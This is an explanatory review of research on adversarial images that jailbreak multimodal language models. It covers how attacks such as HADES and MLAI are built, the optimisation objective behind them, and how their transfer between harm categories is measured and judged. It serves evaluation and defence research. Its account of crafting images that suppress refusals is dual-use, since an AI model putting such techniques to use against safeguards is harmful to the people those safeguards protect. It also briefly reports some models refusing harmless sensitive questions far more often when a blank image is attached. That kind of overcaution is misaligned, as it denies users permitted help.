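# Transfer of adversarial images between categories of harmful content, and the role of semantic similarity

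## Adversarial images, harm categories and kinds of transfer

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Its developers train it to refuse certain requests. An adversarial image is a picture that, when added to such a request, can sometimes get the model to answer anyway. Its maker usually has one kind of request in mind, such as illegal activity. Transfer between categories means that the same image also works with requests of another kind, such as malware or sexual content. It is an open question how often this happens, and whether it happens more when the two kinds are close in meaning. The answer affects whether a safeguard has to recognise dangerous topics or a general weakness in how the model handles pictures.

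A request for help forging a parking permit can serve as the example. The forgery is plainly illegal, a model with safety training should refuse the request, and reading about it harms nobody.

### How an image enters the model

A language model turns text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that it can calculate with. A picture has to arrive in the same form. *LLaVA*, an open model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, does this in two steps. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of features, and a projection then converts the features into vectors of the same length as the model's word vectors. For LLaVA, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives the count: the picture becomes 576 patches, each patch yields one visual token, and the visual tokens join the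 text tokens in a single sequence. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, write the whole process in one line:

$$y = M([W \cdot E(i),\ t])$$

Here $i$ is the image, $E$ the encoder, $W$ the projection, $t$ the text of the request, $M$ the language model and $y$ its answer. The square brackets join the two token sequences end to end. In the example, $t$ is the sentence asking for help with the forgery, and $i$ might be a photograph of a permit behind a windscreen.

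The first LLaVA used a single matrix for the projection, while *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of such models, describes a small neural network instead. Some models connect the image and text sides differently. Flamingo, for instance, brings in image features through extra attention layers, so the formula fits it only loosely. Where the formula does fit, $M$ receives image and text features in one sequence, and any refusal behavior it has learned must work on that mixed input.

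### Refusal training, and why a picture can weaken it

Developers teach a language model to refuse after its main training, by training it further on harmful requests until it declines them. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), harmful examples that combine pictures and text are much harder to collect than harmful text, so multimodal models mostly inherit their refusals from the language model inside them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI, for GPT-5, moved from a yes-or-no decision about the request to a reward that penalises unsafe content in the answer according to its severity. A model trained this way may give a harmless partial answer to a harmful request about parking permits, and someone who only counts refusals would misjudge that answer.

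Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, give two reasons why images are a weak point. Attackers have far more room for small adjustments in images, because pixel values vary almost continuously while text comes in discrete units. And teaching a language model to use images changes its weights, which can undo part of its safety training. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, are sceptical of the second reason, citing earlier work in which the language model lost little of its safety on text after that training. They instead study how an image changes the model's activations. Using LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, they compared each request with an image to a version with a written caption in place of the image. They trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless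 requests using activations from the caption versions. When applied to the image versions, it labelled about 70% of the harmful requests safe. *MMAligner* (2026) likewise finds that harmful requests with images fall on the non-refusal side of a boundary learned from text.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an explanation based on attention. In the layers where refusal forms, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text tokens, while the harmful parts of images received 2.98% of the attention to image tokens. The gap is suggestive, but the two percentages have different bases, and attention to an image may be spread over hundreds of tokens.

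*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurements of how much an image can weaken safety alignment. It tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless picture that the model did not need in order to answer. The model gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of the questions with the picture, 1.91% without it, 5.52% with a caption in its place, and 56.87% with a blank image. The rate for blank images complicates any claim about transfer, because an image from a different harm category than the question may succeed merely because it is an image. The gap was smaller on a second set of 330 prompts whose wording was itself written to defeat refusal, with unsafe answers to 21.52% with pictures and 12.73% without.

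Not all newer models behave like this. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models, and five refused openly harmful questions more than 90% of the time regardless of the accompanying image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% with text alone to 76.9% with a harmful image. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any image, even a blank one.

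In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar strictness in some commercial models. When they attached a blank canvas to harmless questions on sensitive subjects, refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 12% to 63%, while refusals by Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. On two open models, attachment lowered refusals. A picture therefore weakens refusal in some models, but we can't assume it will do so in an untested one.

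### Scene images and optimised images

A scene image works through what it visibly shows. In the example, this could be a generated picture of a permit, or a drawing of someone at a desk with a printer and a stack of permits. Written text also counts, since the model has to read it. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of such images. It has three for each question: a generated picture of the question's key phrase, the phrase written as text, and the two combined, one above the other.

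How often the attack succeeds depends a good deal on the form of the image. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives an answer judged harmful. On questions about illegal activity, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an ASR of 5.25% with text alone, 22.68% with the generated picture and 79.38% with the written phrase. In both image conditions, the text also changed, referring to the image instead of naming the key phrase. In the example, the text would ask how to forge "this document" and the image would supply the words "parking permit". Swapping in an image from another category therefore changes the request itself, so a success is not evidence of transfer. A test of transfer needs a text that states the full request on its own.

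An optimised image works through its pixel values, and it may look like random noise or like an ordinary photograph with faint noise over it. Its maker needs the model's internal weights, because the method uses gradients, which tell how a small change in each pixel would alter the probability of a given reply. In general form the objective is

$$i^{*} = \arg\min_{i \in B} \sum_{j=1}^{m} -\log p(y_j \mid i,\ t_j)$$

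where $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the training requests, $y_j$ is the reply that the maker has chosen for request $j$, $p$ is the probability the model gives to that reply, and $B$ is the set of permitted images. The negative logarithm shrinks towards zero as a reply becomes certain, so the sum is smallest for the image that makes the chosen replies likeliest overall. The same $i$ stands in every term, and one image therefore has to serve all $m$ requests.

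The objective does not include a category. An optimised image has a source category only because its maker drew the training requests from one, such as a category covering forgery, theft and smuggling. Ye and colleagues describe another version, in which the objective is a sum over chosen replies alone, without requests. The image's source is then the subject of those replies, if they share one.

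A single image can also combine the two kinds. HADES, an attack by Li, Guo and colleagues, stacks an optimised image, made separately for each category, on top of a generated scene and a written phrase. A success rate for the combined image doesn't show which part made the attack succeed.

### What counts as a category

A harm category is a group of prohibited requests in a benchmark, and every benchmark defines its own. MM-SafetyBench has 13, called scenarios: illegal activity, hate speech, malware generation, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, pornography, political lobbying, privacy violation, legal opinion, financial advice, health consultation and government decisions. They contain 1,680 questions in total, ranging from 44 on malware to 167 on financial advice. In the malware category, one changed answer moves the ASR by more than two percentage points.

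The definition of "unsafe" varies across these scenarios. In eight of them, an answer is unsafe if it contains harmful content. In the two political scenarios, it is unsafe if the model expresses a political opinion. In the legal, financial and health scenarios, it is unsafe unless the model says it is not qualified and warns about risk. Without any image, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 79% to 95% of the time in the political, legal, financial and health scenarios, and 3% to 26% of the time in the other eight. The high rates leave little room for an adversarial image to increase them, so an average over all 13 scenarios hides much of the image's effect.

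The HADES dataset has 750 requests in five categories: violence, financial and property crime, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. Li, Guo and colleagues chose these categories because they relate to visible things. Each category has 50 keywords, with three requests for each keyword.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests for testing text-only models, so an experimenter has to add the images. Souly, Lu and colleagues compared the usage policies of several AI companies and kept six categories that all of them forbid: violence; non-violent crimes; sexual content; illegal goods and services; disinformation and deception; and hate, harassment and discrimination. Each category has at least 50 requests.

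AdvBench-M adds images to requests from an older text benchmark, AdvBench, and sorts them into eight categories. Souly and colleagues criticise AdvBench for repetition, since 24 of its 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions. This is a problem for studying transfer, because if the training and test requests in a category are nearly identical, an image that succeeds on the test requests has barely transferred.

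The lists cut the same ground along different lines. Going by the names of the categories alone, a few requests would fall as follows.

| Request | MM-SafetyBench | HADES | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging a parking permit | Illegal activity, or fraud | Financial and property crime | Non-violent crimes, or illegal goods and services |
| A program that secretly records a flatmate's typing | Malware generation | Privacy violation | Non-violent crimes |
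| Sexual content | Pornography | No category | Sexual content |
| Cruelty to animals | No category of its own | Animal abuse | No category of its own |
| Personal financial advice | Financial advice | No category | No category |

Suppose an image made for the permit request also works for the secret recording program. This counts as transfer between categories on MM-SafetyBench, but as transfer within a category on StrongREJECT, where both requests can be classed as non-violent crimes. A benchmark with many narrow categories will therefore tend to show more transfer between categories than one with a few broad ones, even with the same model and images.

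### Three kinds of transfer

The least demanding kind of transfer is to a different request in the same category, on the same model. For example, an image made for the permit request transfers in this sense if it also works with a request about shoplifting, provided both count as illegal activity. An image made for many requests at once, as in the objective above, should transfer more easily in this way, because requests from the same category were used to make it.

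In transfer to another category, the model stays the same but the requests come from a different category of harm. For example, the permit image is now paired with the request for the recording program, so the source category is illegal activity and the target category is malware generation.

Much of the literature refers only to transfer across prompts, which can mean transfer within a harm category or between categories. Ye and colleagues, for example, describe methods that make one image mislead a model under many different prompts, but a new prompt may be a rewording, a different request in the same category or a request about something else entirely. The term "universal image", for one image that works with many different harmful requests on the same model, is ambiguous in the same way. Whether a universal image has transferred between categories depends on which requests were used to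 train it and which were used to test it.

In cross-model transfer, the attacker keeps the request and changes the model, for example by sending the permit image, made with LLaVA, to a different system with the same permit request. A scene image needs little more than recognition to transfer, since a second model that can make out a parking permit receives the same visible content, although it may still refuse the request. An optimised image is fitted to the weights of the model that produced it, so it is more likely to transfer if the second model shares the first one's image encoder. Ye and colleagues report one such attempt on Google's Bard, a commercial chatbot of 2023, whose weights the attackers did not have. Images made with other encoders led Bard to describe pictures wrongly in 22% of cases. This figure covers only wrong descriptions, so it does not show that the images would overcome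 refusals of harmful requests at the same rate.

An experiment can change the category and the model at the same time. If the permit image then fails with the malware request on a second model, either change could be the cause. Only testing the malware request on the original model can distinguish between them.

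## How transfer between categories is measured

To measure transfer between categories, an experimenter keeps the model fixed and tests images made for each category on requests from every category. The attack success rates go into a transfer matrix, with source categories as rows and target categories as columns. For example, the cell in the illegal activity row and the malware column gives the share of malware requests that the model answers harmfully when they are paired with an image made for illegal activity.

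### Filling the matrix

The experimenter chooses the categories, collects requests for each, and splits each set in two, one part for making that category's images and the other for testing. The experimenter then gives the model each image with every test request from all categories. A judge, which can be a trained model or a simple rule, labels each answer harmful or harmless. The results form a matrix with one cell for each pairing of image category and request category, so the five categories of HADES give 25 cells and the 13 scenarios of MM-SafetyBench give 169.

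Let $x_i$ be an image made for category $i$, and let $t_{j1}, \dots, t_{jN_j}$ be the test requests of category $j$. The cell is then

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{k=1}^{N_j} J\big(M(x_i,\ t_{jk})\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, and $J$ is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if it does not. Li and colleagues define the ASR this way for HADES. Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models*, use the same formula for MLAI, an attack that starts from a generated scene and then optimises its pixels.

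Splitting the requests matters most on the diagonal, where source and target are the same category. Li and colleagues optimised each image on one category's requests from the same dataset that supplied their test requests. An image may therefore do well on its own category because it fits those particular requests, which weren't used to make the other categories' images. If so, the comparison understates transfer, because part of the drop in success on other categories would also occur on new requests from the same category.

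The model should also get the same number of attempts in every cell. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that a request with success probability $p$ on one attempt succeeds at least once in $K$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. A 20% chance becomes 67% over five attempts. HADES allows open models up to five retries, but stops once the model names the keyword shown in the image, whether or not the answer is harmful. These retries therefore probably inflate the ASR less than repeated attempts at a harmful answer would, but the result still isn't strictly comparable with a text-only figure from a single attempt.

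### Base rates and retained gain

A cell can show a high ASR even if the adversarial image has no effect, because some categories have a high base rate, which is the ASR on the same requests without the image. When Hao and colleagues sent MiniGPT-4 the requests as plain text, it gave harmful answers to 84.33% of those for financial advice and 74.56% for legal opinions, but only 1.92% for illegal activity and 3.17% for fraud. An image made for fraud could therefore reach 84% on financial advice without having any effect.

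| Category (MiniGPT-4, 2024) | Base rate, plain text | ASR with the category's own MLAI images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 1.92% | 70.24% | 68.32 |
| Fraud | 3.17% | 50.67% | 47.50 |
| Malware generation | 3.32% | 50.28% | 46.96 |
| Legal opinion | 74.56% | 95.16% | 20.60 |
| Financial advice | 84.33% | 100% | 15.67 |
| Government decisions | 90.29% | 97.85% | 7.56 |

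Base rates also depend on the model. For malware, Hao and colleagues measured a base rate of 30.75% on the model they call LLaVA-2, about nine times the rate on MiniGPT-4.

Some of the high base rates come from the broader definition of harm in the legal, financial and health scenarios. Chouldechova and colleagues found another cause, harmless requests, in a text benchmark with base rates of 80% to 94% in categories such as adult content. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. They considered only one of the ten requests in the political category a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if answered. Subtracting the base rate doesn't help in such a category, because success there has little to do with harm.

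Where the requests are sound, retained gain gives a fairer comparison. It is the rise over the base rate that an image from another category achieves, divided by the rise that the category's own image achieves:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - B_j}{A_{jj} - B_j}$$

Here $B_j$ is the base rate of target category $j$. A transfer score of 1 means that the other category's image works as well as the target category's own, 0 means that it adds nothing, and a negative score means that it makes harmful answers rarer. Even a blank image raises the ASR of some models, so to measure the effect of the image's content, experimenters should measure $B_j$ with a blank or unrelated image attached.

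The next table uses invented numbers. Each cell gives the ASR, with the retained gain in brackets.

| Invented example | Target: illegal activity | Target: malware | Target: financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial image (base rate) | 5% | 10% | 80% |
| Image for illegal activity | 65% (1) | 50% (0.80) | 84% (0.40) |
| Image for malware | 45% (0.67) | 60% (1) | 82% (0.20) |
| Image for financial advice | 20% (0.25) | 15% (0.10) | 90% (1) |

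Transfer from illegal activity to financial advice has the highest raw ASR, at 84%, followed by malware to financial advice, at 82%, and then illegal activity to malware. Transfer from illegal activity to malware ranks first by retained gain, at (50 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.80, followed by malware to illegal activity, at 0.67. Malware to financial advice drops from second to fifth of the six pairs.

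Retained gain becomes unstable when a category's own image adds little. In the example, one percentage point of error in a cell changes $R$ by 0.02 in the malware column and by 0.10 in the financial advice column. With the 7.56-point gain that Hao and colleagues measured for government decisions, the same error would change $R$ by 0.13. A poor image on the diagonal also raises $R$ for every other image in its column. If the malware image had reached only 35%, the retained gain from illegal activity to malware would have been 1.6, with no change in the illegal activity image. It is therefore best to report the gain in points alongside $R$.

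### Strong images, easy targets and real pairings

Even a high retained gain does not show that two categories have anything in common. Some images are strong and work on nearly every target, which raises a whole row of the matrix. Some targets are easy for nearly every image, which raises a whole column. A simple model separates these effects from what is particular to a pair:

$$R_{ij} = m + r_i + c_j + p_{ij}$$

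where $m$ is the overall average, $r_i$ the row effect of source category $i$, $c_j$ the column effect of target category $j$, and $p_{ij}$ the pairing effect. The claim that categories close in meaning transfer better to each other is a claim about $p_{ij}$ alone.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an illegal activity image raises the ASR by 50 points on malware and 40 on hate speech, while a pornography image raises it by 30 and 20. There is no pairing effect between illegal activity and malware here, even though the gain of 50 is the largest of the four. Both images raise the ASR by 10 points more on malware than on hate speech, and the illegal activity image raises it by 20 points more than the pornography image on both targets. If the illegal activity image had raised the ASR on malware by 65 points instead, the difference between the differences would have been (65 − 40) −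 (30 − 20) = 15 points, which would have been evidence of a pairing effect.

Three categories are too few for this analysis. Apart from the diagonal, where $R$ is always 1, the 3-by-3 example has six values, and the model without pairing effects has five free parameters. That model reproduces all six values to within 0.02, including the apparent link between illegal activity and malware. More data on the same three categories would not help, because with three categories any pattern of mutual closeness can be rewritten as row and column effects. Five categories, as in HADES, give 20 values for 9 parameters, and 13 categories give 156 values for 25.

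Adding up effects in percentage points also works badly near 0% and 100%, where an image has little room to lower or raise the rate. A logistic mixed model avoids this by modeling the log odds that each answer is a success. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, used such a model to compare four commercial systems on 726 prompts, half with images and half without. Their model included an offset for each prompt and each human rater, so that an unusually easy prompt or a strict rater would not distort the comparison. They found text-only prompts slightly more effective than those with images. For a transfer matrix, the same approach would include source, target and pairing effects, plus an offset for each request and each image.

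### How much depends on the judge

The two attacks from 2024, HADES and MLAI, both use yes-or-no verdicts from Beaver-dam-7B, a model trained on human feedback about categories of harm. The StrongREJECT rubric instead gives a score from 0 to 1. A language model determines whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. Refusals score 0, and other answers get the average of the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) counts a score of at least 0.5 as a success.

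Keyword matching is the crudest of the three methods because it counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Souly and colleagues compared it with human scores and found that it overestimated success by an average of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its rank correlation with the human scores was −0.394. Keyword matching is especially unsuitable for optimised images because their makers often train them to produce an agreeable reply, which would count as a success even if the model then wrote nothing useful.

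*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. JADES agreed with the labels best, and StrongREJECT also did well. Beaver-dam-7B was not among the six, so this comparison provides little evidence about how reliable the HADES and MLAI figures are.

In an October 2026 study of which image properties make an attack succeed, Chen and colleagues reported how much the choice of judge mattered. On Gemma-3-4B, they compared the rubric with a separate model fine-tuned for StrongREJECT scoring. Across four kinds of image, the two judges' ASRs differed by about 0.02, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.10. The largest difference, 18 percentage points, exceeds many of the effects that researchers try to detect in transfer experiments. They also had a person label 250 answers, oversampling those near the threshold, where verdicts are hardest. The rubric's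 verdicts matched the person's on 80% of them, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.594.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

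Retained gain is unaffected by judge errors that depend only on the target category. The formula implies that such errors multiply the true gain of every image in column $j$ of the transfer matrix by $\text{TPR}_j - \text{FPR}_j$. This factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of $R_{ij}$. For example, a judge that is too strict about fraud and too lenient about hate speech would distort the raw ASRs but leave the retained gains unchanged. Errors that depend on the image do not cancel, and the uneven gaps that Chen and colleagues found suggest that these errors are common.

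*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found both kinds of error in text-only attacks. Using 6,642 answers labelled by people, it reported that judges' accuracy varied with the harm category, the attack and the model under attack, and on average was only slightly better than chance. This average probably understates judges' accuracy over a whole experiment, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful. That excluded plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most answers in many tests.

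Using several judges is a useful check but doesn't solve the problem. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes requests on which nearly all the judges agreed and were consistently wrong. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini did so less often but agreed less with people overall.

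The most reliable check is to have people label a sample of answers from every column and every kind of image. Raters can agree closely enough for this. Van Doren and Ford's 17 raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Sampling error, and why one image is not enough

HADES has 150 requests in each category. If the true ASR in a cell is 50%, the standard error is

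$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{150}} \approx 0.041$$

and the 95% margin is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. For the 44 malware questions of MM-SafetyBench it is about 15 points. Even the 8 points may be optimistic, because every keyword has three requests. If those three always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be only 50 requests, with a margin of about 14 points.

Retained gain combines three uncertain numbers, so its margin of error can be large. In the invented example, with 150 independent requests in each cell, the retained gain of 0.80 from illegal activity to malware has a margin of error of about 0.2. The retained gain of 0.40 from illegal activity to financial advice has a margin of about 0.7, so the true value could easily be anywhere from no transfer to complete transfer.

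Comparisons within a column are more precise because all its images are tested on the same requests. Two images can then be compared with McNemar's test, which uses only the requests on which their verdicts differ. With 313 requests, Chen and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 6 to 10 points this way. If verdicts differed as often in HADES, its 150 requests per category would be enough to detect differences of about 9 to 14 points.

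Chance also affects the results because the model may answer the same input differently each time. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B the same image and request repeatedly, a pair of attempts received different verdicts 10% to 12% of the time on average. Averaging several attempts for each request reduces this noise.

None of this accounts for chance variation in how an image is made. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of text attacks, treats the creation of an attack as a separate source of random variation. For images, Hao and colleagues found that success rates varied considerably when they repeated an attack from different starting pictures. In their fraud scenario, images saved at different stages of optimisation also succeeded on different requests. If HADES's single optimised image for violence has a high success rate on self-harm requests, the cause may be the category or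 a lucky run of the optimiser, and testing the image on more requests cannot distinguish between them.

With $k$ independently made images, the variance of a cell's average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{image}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{request}}}{N_j}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{image}}$ is the spread in ASR between images made in the same way, and $\sigma_{\text{request}}$ is the spread between requests. Suppose that images for the same category typically differ by 10 points, an invented figure, and that the ASR is 50%. One image and 150 requests then give a margin of about 21 points. Ten times as many requests would reduce it only to 20, while five images with the original 150 requests would bring it down to 12.

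The images must be independent, with a new starting picture and a new selection of training requests for each. MLAI uses several images for each attack, but it saves them from a single optimisation run, so they share any chance effects of that run.

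## Experiments that swapped images between categories

Three experiments from 2024 tested images made for one harm category on requests from other categories. In two of them, success depended on which categories were paired, and the researchers attributed this to how similar the categories were in meaning. In the third, images worked nearly as well on other categories as on their own. Newer models have since superseded all of those tested.

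### The pairs that stood out

In March 2024, Li and colleagues tested transfer between the five categories of HADES. They used a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat-7B, a language model with more safety training than the one in LLaVA-1.5. Images for violence, self-harm and animal abuse transferred well to one another's requests, as did images for privacy violation and financial crime. Li and colleagues attribute this to similarities among the requests. Those about violence and self-harm often involve physical acts such as hitting, while those about privacy and financial crime tend to involve abstract concepts such as eavesdropping and forgery.

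Hao and colleagues published a similar test in November 2024, using 13 scenarios with the same names as those in MM-SafetyBench. Images for illegal activity transferred well to malware requests, and images for fraud transferred well to requests for legal opinions. Images also transferred well in the opposite direction for both pairs. Images for pornography transferred least. The explanation is again shared actions and ideas, since requests in the first pair involve creating or using things, and those in the second involve concealing or deceiving. Hao and colleagues do not say which model produced these results, but their main experiments used MiniGPT-4 and a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters.

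Both papers give the individual rates only in a figure, and the text describes only the pattern. That description does not show how large the differences were or whether they exceeded sampling error.

### Which part of the image moved

A HADES image has three parts: an optimised image, a generated scene and a written phrase. Li and colleagues say they transferred the scene, but they more likely transferred the optimised image. They describe the transferred part as "trained" on a particular category or model, which does not fit how they make scenes. An image generator draws a scene for each request from a written description, which a language model revises several times to make the scene more harmful. The optimised image is trained, and each category has exactly one, so it is the natural part to swap. The same sentence in the paper also covers tests between models, and only the optimised image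 is made with a particular target model. However, an explanation based on physical acts and abstract concepts suits the scene better.

The difference matters because one part can show a larger effect than the other. Li and colleagues measured the following rates on the same LLaVA model with images kept in their own category.

| Target category (LLaVA, March 2024) | Written phrase only | Scene added | Optimised image added as well |
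|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 53.33% | 78.00% | 84.67% |
| Violence | 55.33% | 80.00% | 87.33% |
| Financial crime | 44.00% | 74.00% | 89.33% |
| Animal abuse | 20.00% | 51.33% | 76.00% |
| Self-harm | 15.33% | 41.33% | 75.33% |

If only the optimised image was swapped, each request kept its own scene and written phrase. For privacy requests, the scene and phrase alone gave an ASR of 78%, and the category's own optimised image added less than 7 points. A financial crime image could therefore reach about 80% on privacy requests while adding nothing. With 150 requests, the sampling error of about 8 points is larger than the gain from the category's own image, so transfer from financial crime to privacy is almost impossible to establish. Self-harm and animal abuse are better targets because their own optimised images added 34 and 25 points. If violence images raised those rates nearly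 as much, they clearly transferred. To show that meaning mattered, violence images would also have to raise the ASR on the same requests more than privacy violation and financial crime images did.

Swapping the scene instead could change the ASR more, since scenes added 25 to 31 points in every category. But a scene from another category could make the request harder to understand. The text of a HADES request refers to the image for its key phrase, so if the image shows a violent scene above the written name of a privacy offence, it might be unclear which one the text refers to. Even without a scene from another category, moving the key phrase into the image lowered the ASR by 7 and 14 points on two versions of LLaVA-1.5, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to misunderstanding. Lower ASRs for swaps between the two groups of categories might therefore reflect confusion rather than distance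 in meaning.

Li and colleagues compared their judge with three human annotators, using answers from LLaVA-1.5. The success rate measured by the judge was within 3.4 points of the annotators' in every category. However, this check covered only images used on their own category, where the judge rated 83% to 95% of the answers harmful. A judge that is slightly too ready to rate answers harmful would still agree closely with annotators on such a sample, but would overstate the success rates for images that mostly fail.

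It is similarly unclear which images were swapped to make the map of the 13 scenarios. Hao and colleagues call them "generated images" and use the result to justify the first step of MLAI, in which an image generator produces a scene for the category. This suggests that they swapped plain scenes, before any optimisation. But they may instead have swapped finished MLAI images, which also begin as generated scenes. In that case the experiment tested more than visible content, because the images would also carry the effects of training on their own category's requests, which would raise the values on the diagonal of the matrix.

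Similar scenes could also explain the link between fraud and legal opinions. For fraud, Hao and colleagues asked the generator for harmless settings such as business meetings and document processing. A scene for legal opinions could easily look much the same. If two categories have nearly identical images, those images will transfer in both directions regardless of what the requests mean.

### Easy targets and weak images

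Transfer between fraud and legal opinions is not equally informative in both directions, because the base rate on MiniGPT-4 was 74.56% for legal opinions and 3.17% for fraud. If the images transferred equally well both ways, with a retained gain of 0.5, the fraud image would have an ASR of about 85% on legal opinions, only 10 points above the base rate. The legal opinion image would have an ASR of about 27% on fraud, 24 points above the base rate.

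Success with legal opinion images on fraud requests would therefore be evidence of the link, and Hao and colleagues imply that they found it by calling the link bidirectional. The case for a special connection would be stronger if legal opinion images also did better on fraud than, for example, financial advice images did, and if this advantage shrank on other targets. They do not make that comparison in their discussion.

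Some researchers leave out the advice scenarios. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), which proposes a defence for multimodal models, concentrates on the eight scenarios in which users can easily tell whether an answer is harmful, and these do not include legal opinions or financial advice. By that standard, only one of the two links, between illegal activity and malware, has clear-cut harm on both sides. Both categories also have low base rates on MiniGPT-4, so a high rate in either direction would have to come from adding an image. On LLaVA, however, the base rate for malware is about nine times as high, so it matters which model produced the map.

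The categories in this pair overlap. Making malware is often illegal, and Hao and colleagues added requests from AdvBench to the 13 scenarios, sorting each into the scenario that seemed to fit. A request about breaking into someone's computer could go into either category. If both categories contain nearly identical requests, an image made for one can work on the other with hardly any transfer.

Repetition within a category has the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues noticed that certain keywords recur often in the fraud and privacy questions of their benchmark, MM-SafetyBench. An image optimised on some of these questions will work more easily on the rest, which raises the success rate within the category and makes images from other categories look less effective by comparison.

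The pornography result concerns one row of the matrix: images made for this category did poorly on the others. Finished MLAI images for pornography raised the ASR on their own category from 4.14% to 69.01% on MiniGPT-4. If the matrix also used finished images, this would be the best evidence in either paper that an image's effect can be specific to its category. Otherwise, the images may simply have been weak, since Hao and colleagues avoid direct depictions of harm, and a pornography scene made under that rule may contain little for a model to react to. An explanation based on distance in meaning also predicts that other categories' images will fail on pornography requests, but Hao and colleagues do not discuss that column.

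They also report that financial advice images fail on illegal activity, and illustrate this with a single request, for which the attack succeeded with a malware picture and failed with a financial advice picture. They attribute the failure to the lack of any connection between financial advice and illegal activity. One request is weak evidence, and a harmless picture about personal finance may have no more effect than any other unrelated picture, in which case the failure doesn't show how far apart the two categories are.

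### Almost complete transfer in a third test

Niu, Sun and colleagues got a very different result in *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality* (May 2024). They used a version of AdvBench-M with nine classes: violence, financial crimes, property crimes, drug crimes, weapons crimes, cyber crimes, hate, self-harm and false information. For each class, they optimised images on 15 requests, then tested them on the remaining requests from that class and on a pool of requests from the other eight. The model was MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA-2 as its language model, and the judge was Llama Guard 2. They compared three ways of choosing the starting image for optimisation.

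| Starting picture (MiniGPT-4, May 2024) | ASR on own class | ASR on the other eight classes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from any class | 72.03% | 73.42% | −1.39 |
| Best match from the same class | 76.75% | 75.44% | 1.31 |
| Adjusted to resemble the class more closely | 80.13% | 76.61% | 3.52 |

Images trained from a random starting picture did no better on the class whose requests they were trained on than on the other classes. Images whose starting picture matched their class did slightly better on that class, but the difference may be due to chance. The paper's percentages imply that six of the nine classes had only 15 to 18 test requests, so the average ASR on the images' own classes has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points.

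Niu and colleagues do not give a base rate for these requests. On HADES requests, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 2.80% with text alone and 8.80% with a blank image for MiniGPT-4, also built on LLaMA-2. If the base rate here was between these two values, the retained gain for the third row was about 0.95, close to complete transfer.

An average over eight classes could still hide strong and weak pairs. Niu and colleagues published a full nine-by-nine matrix, but its results are for text, not images. They converted the features of each image into text strings and added those strings to requests for LLaMA-2. Strings from every class succeeded easily on financial, property and cyber crimes. Hate and self-harm were hard targets even for their own strings. Strings made for self-harm succeeded on 44.44% of self-harm requests and 78.88% of the others, while strings made for hate succeeded on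 60.00% of hate requests and 81.75% of the others. In these cases, the difficulty of the target mattered more than whether the source matched it.

Niu and colleagues single out two links between classes. Strings for weapons crimes worked well on drug crimes, which similarity in meaning could explain because both involve illegal goods. Strings for violence worked well on false information, which is much harder to explain that way. They leave the reasons for both links to future work, and they do not mention the link from violence to self-harm that Li and colleagues found.

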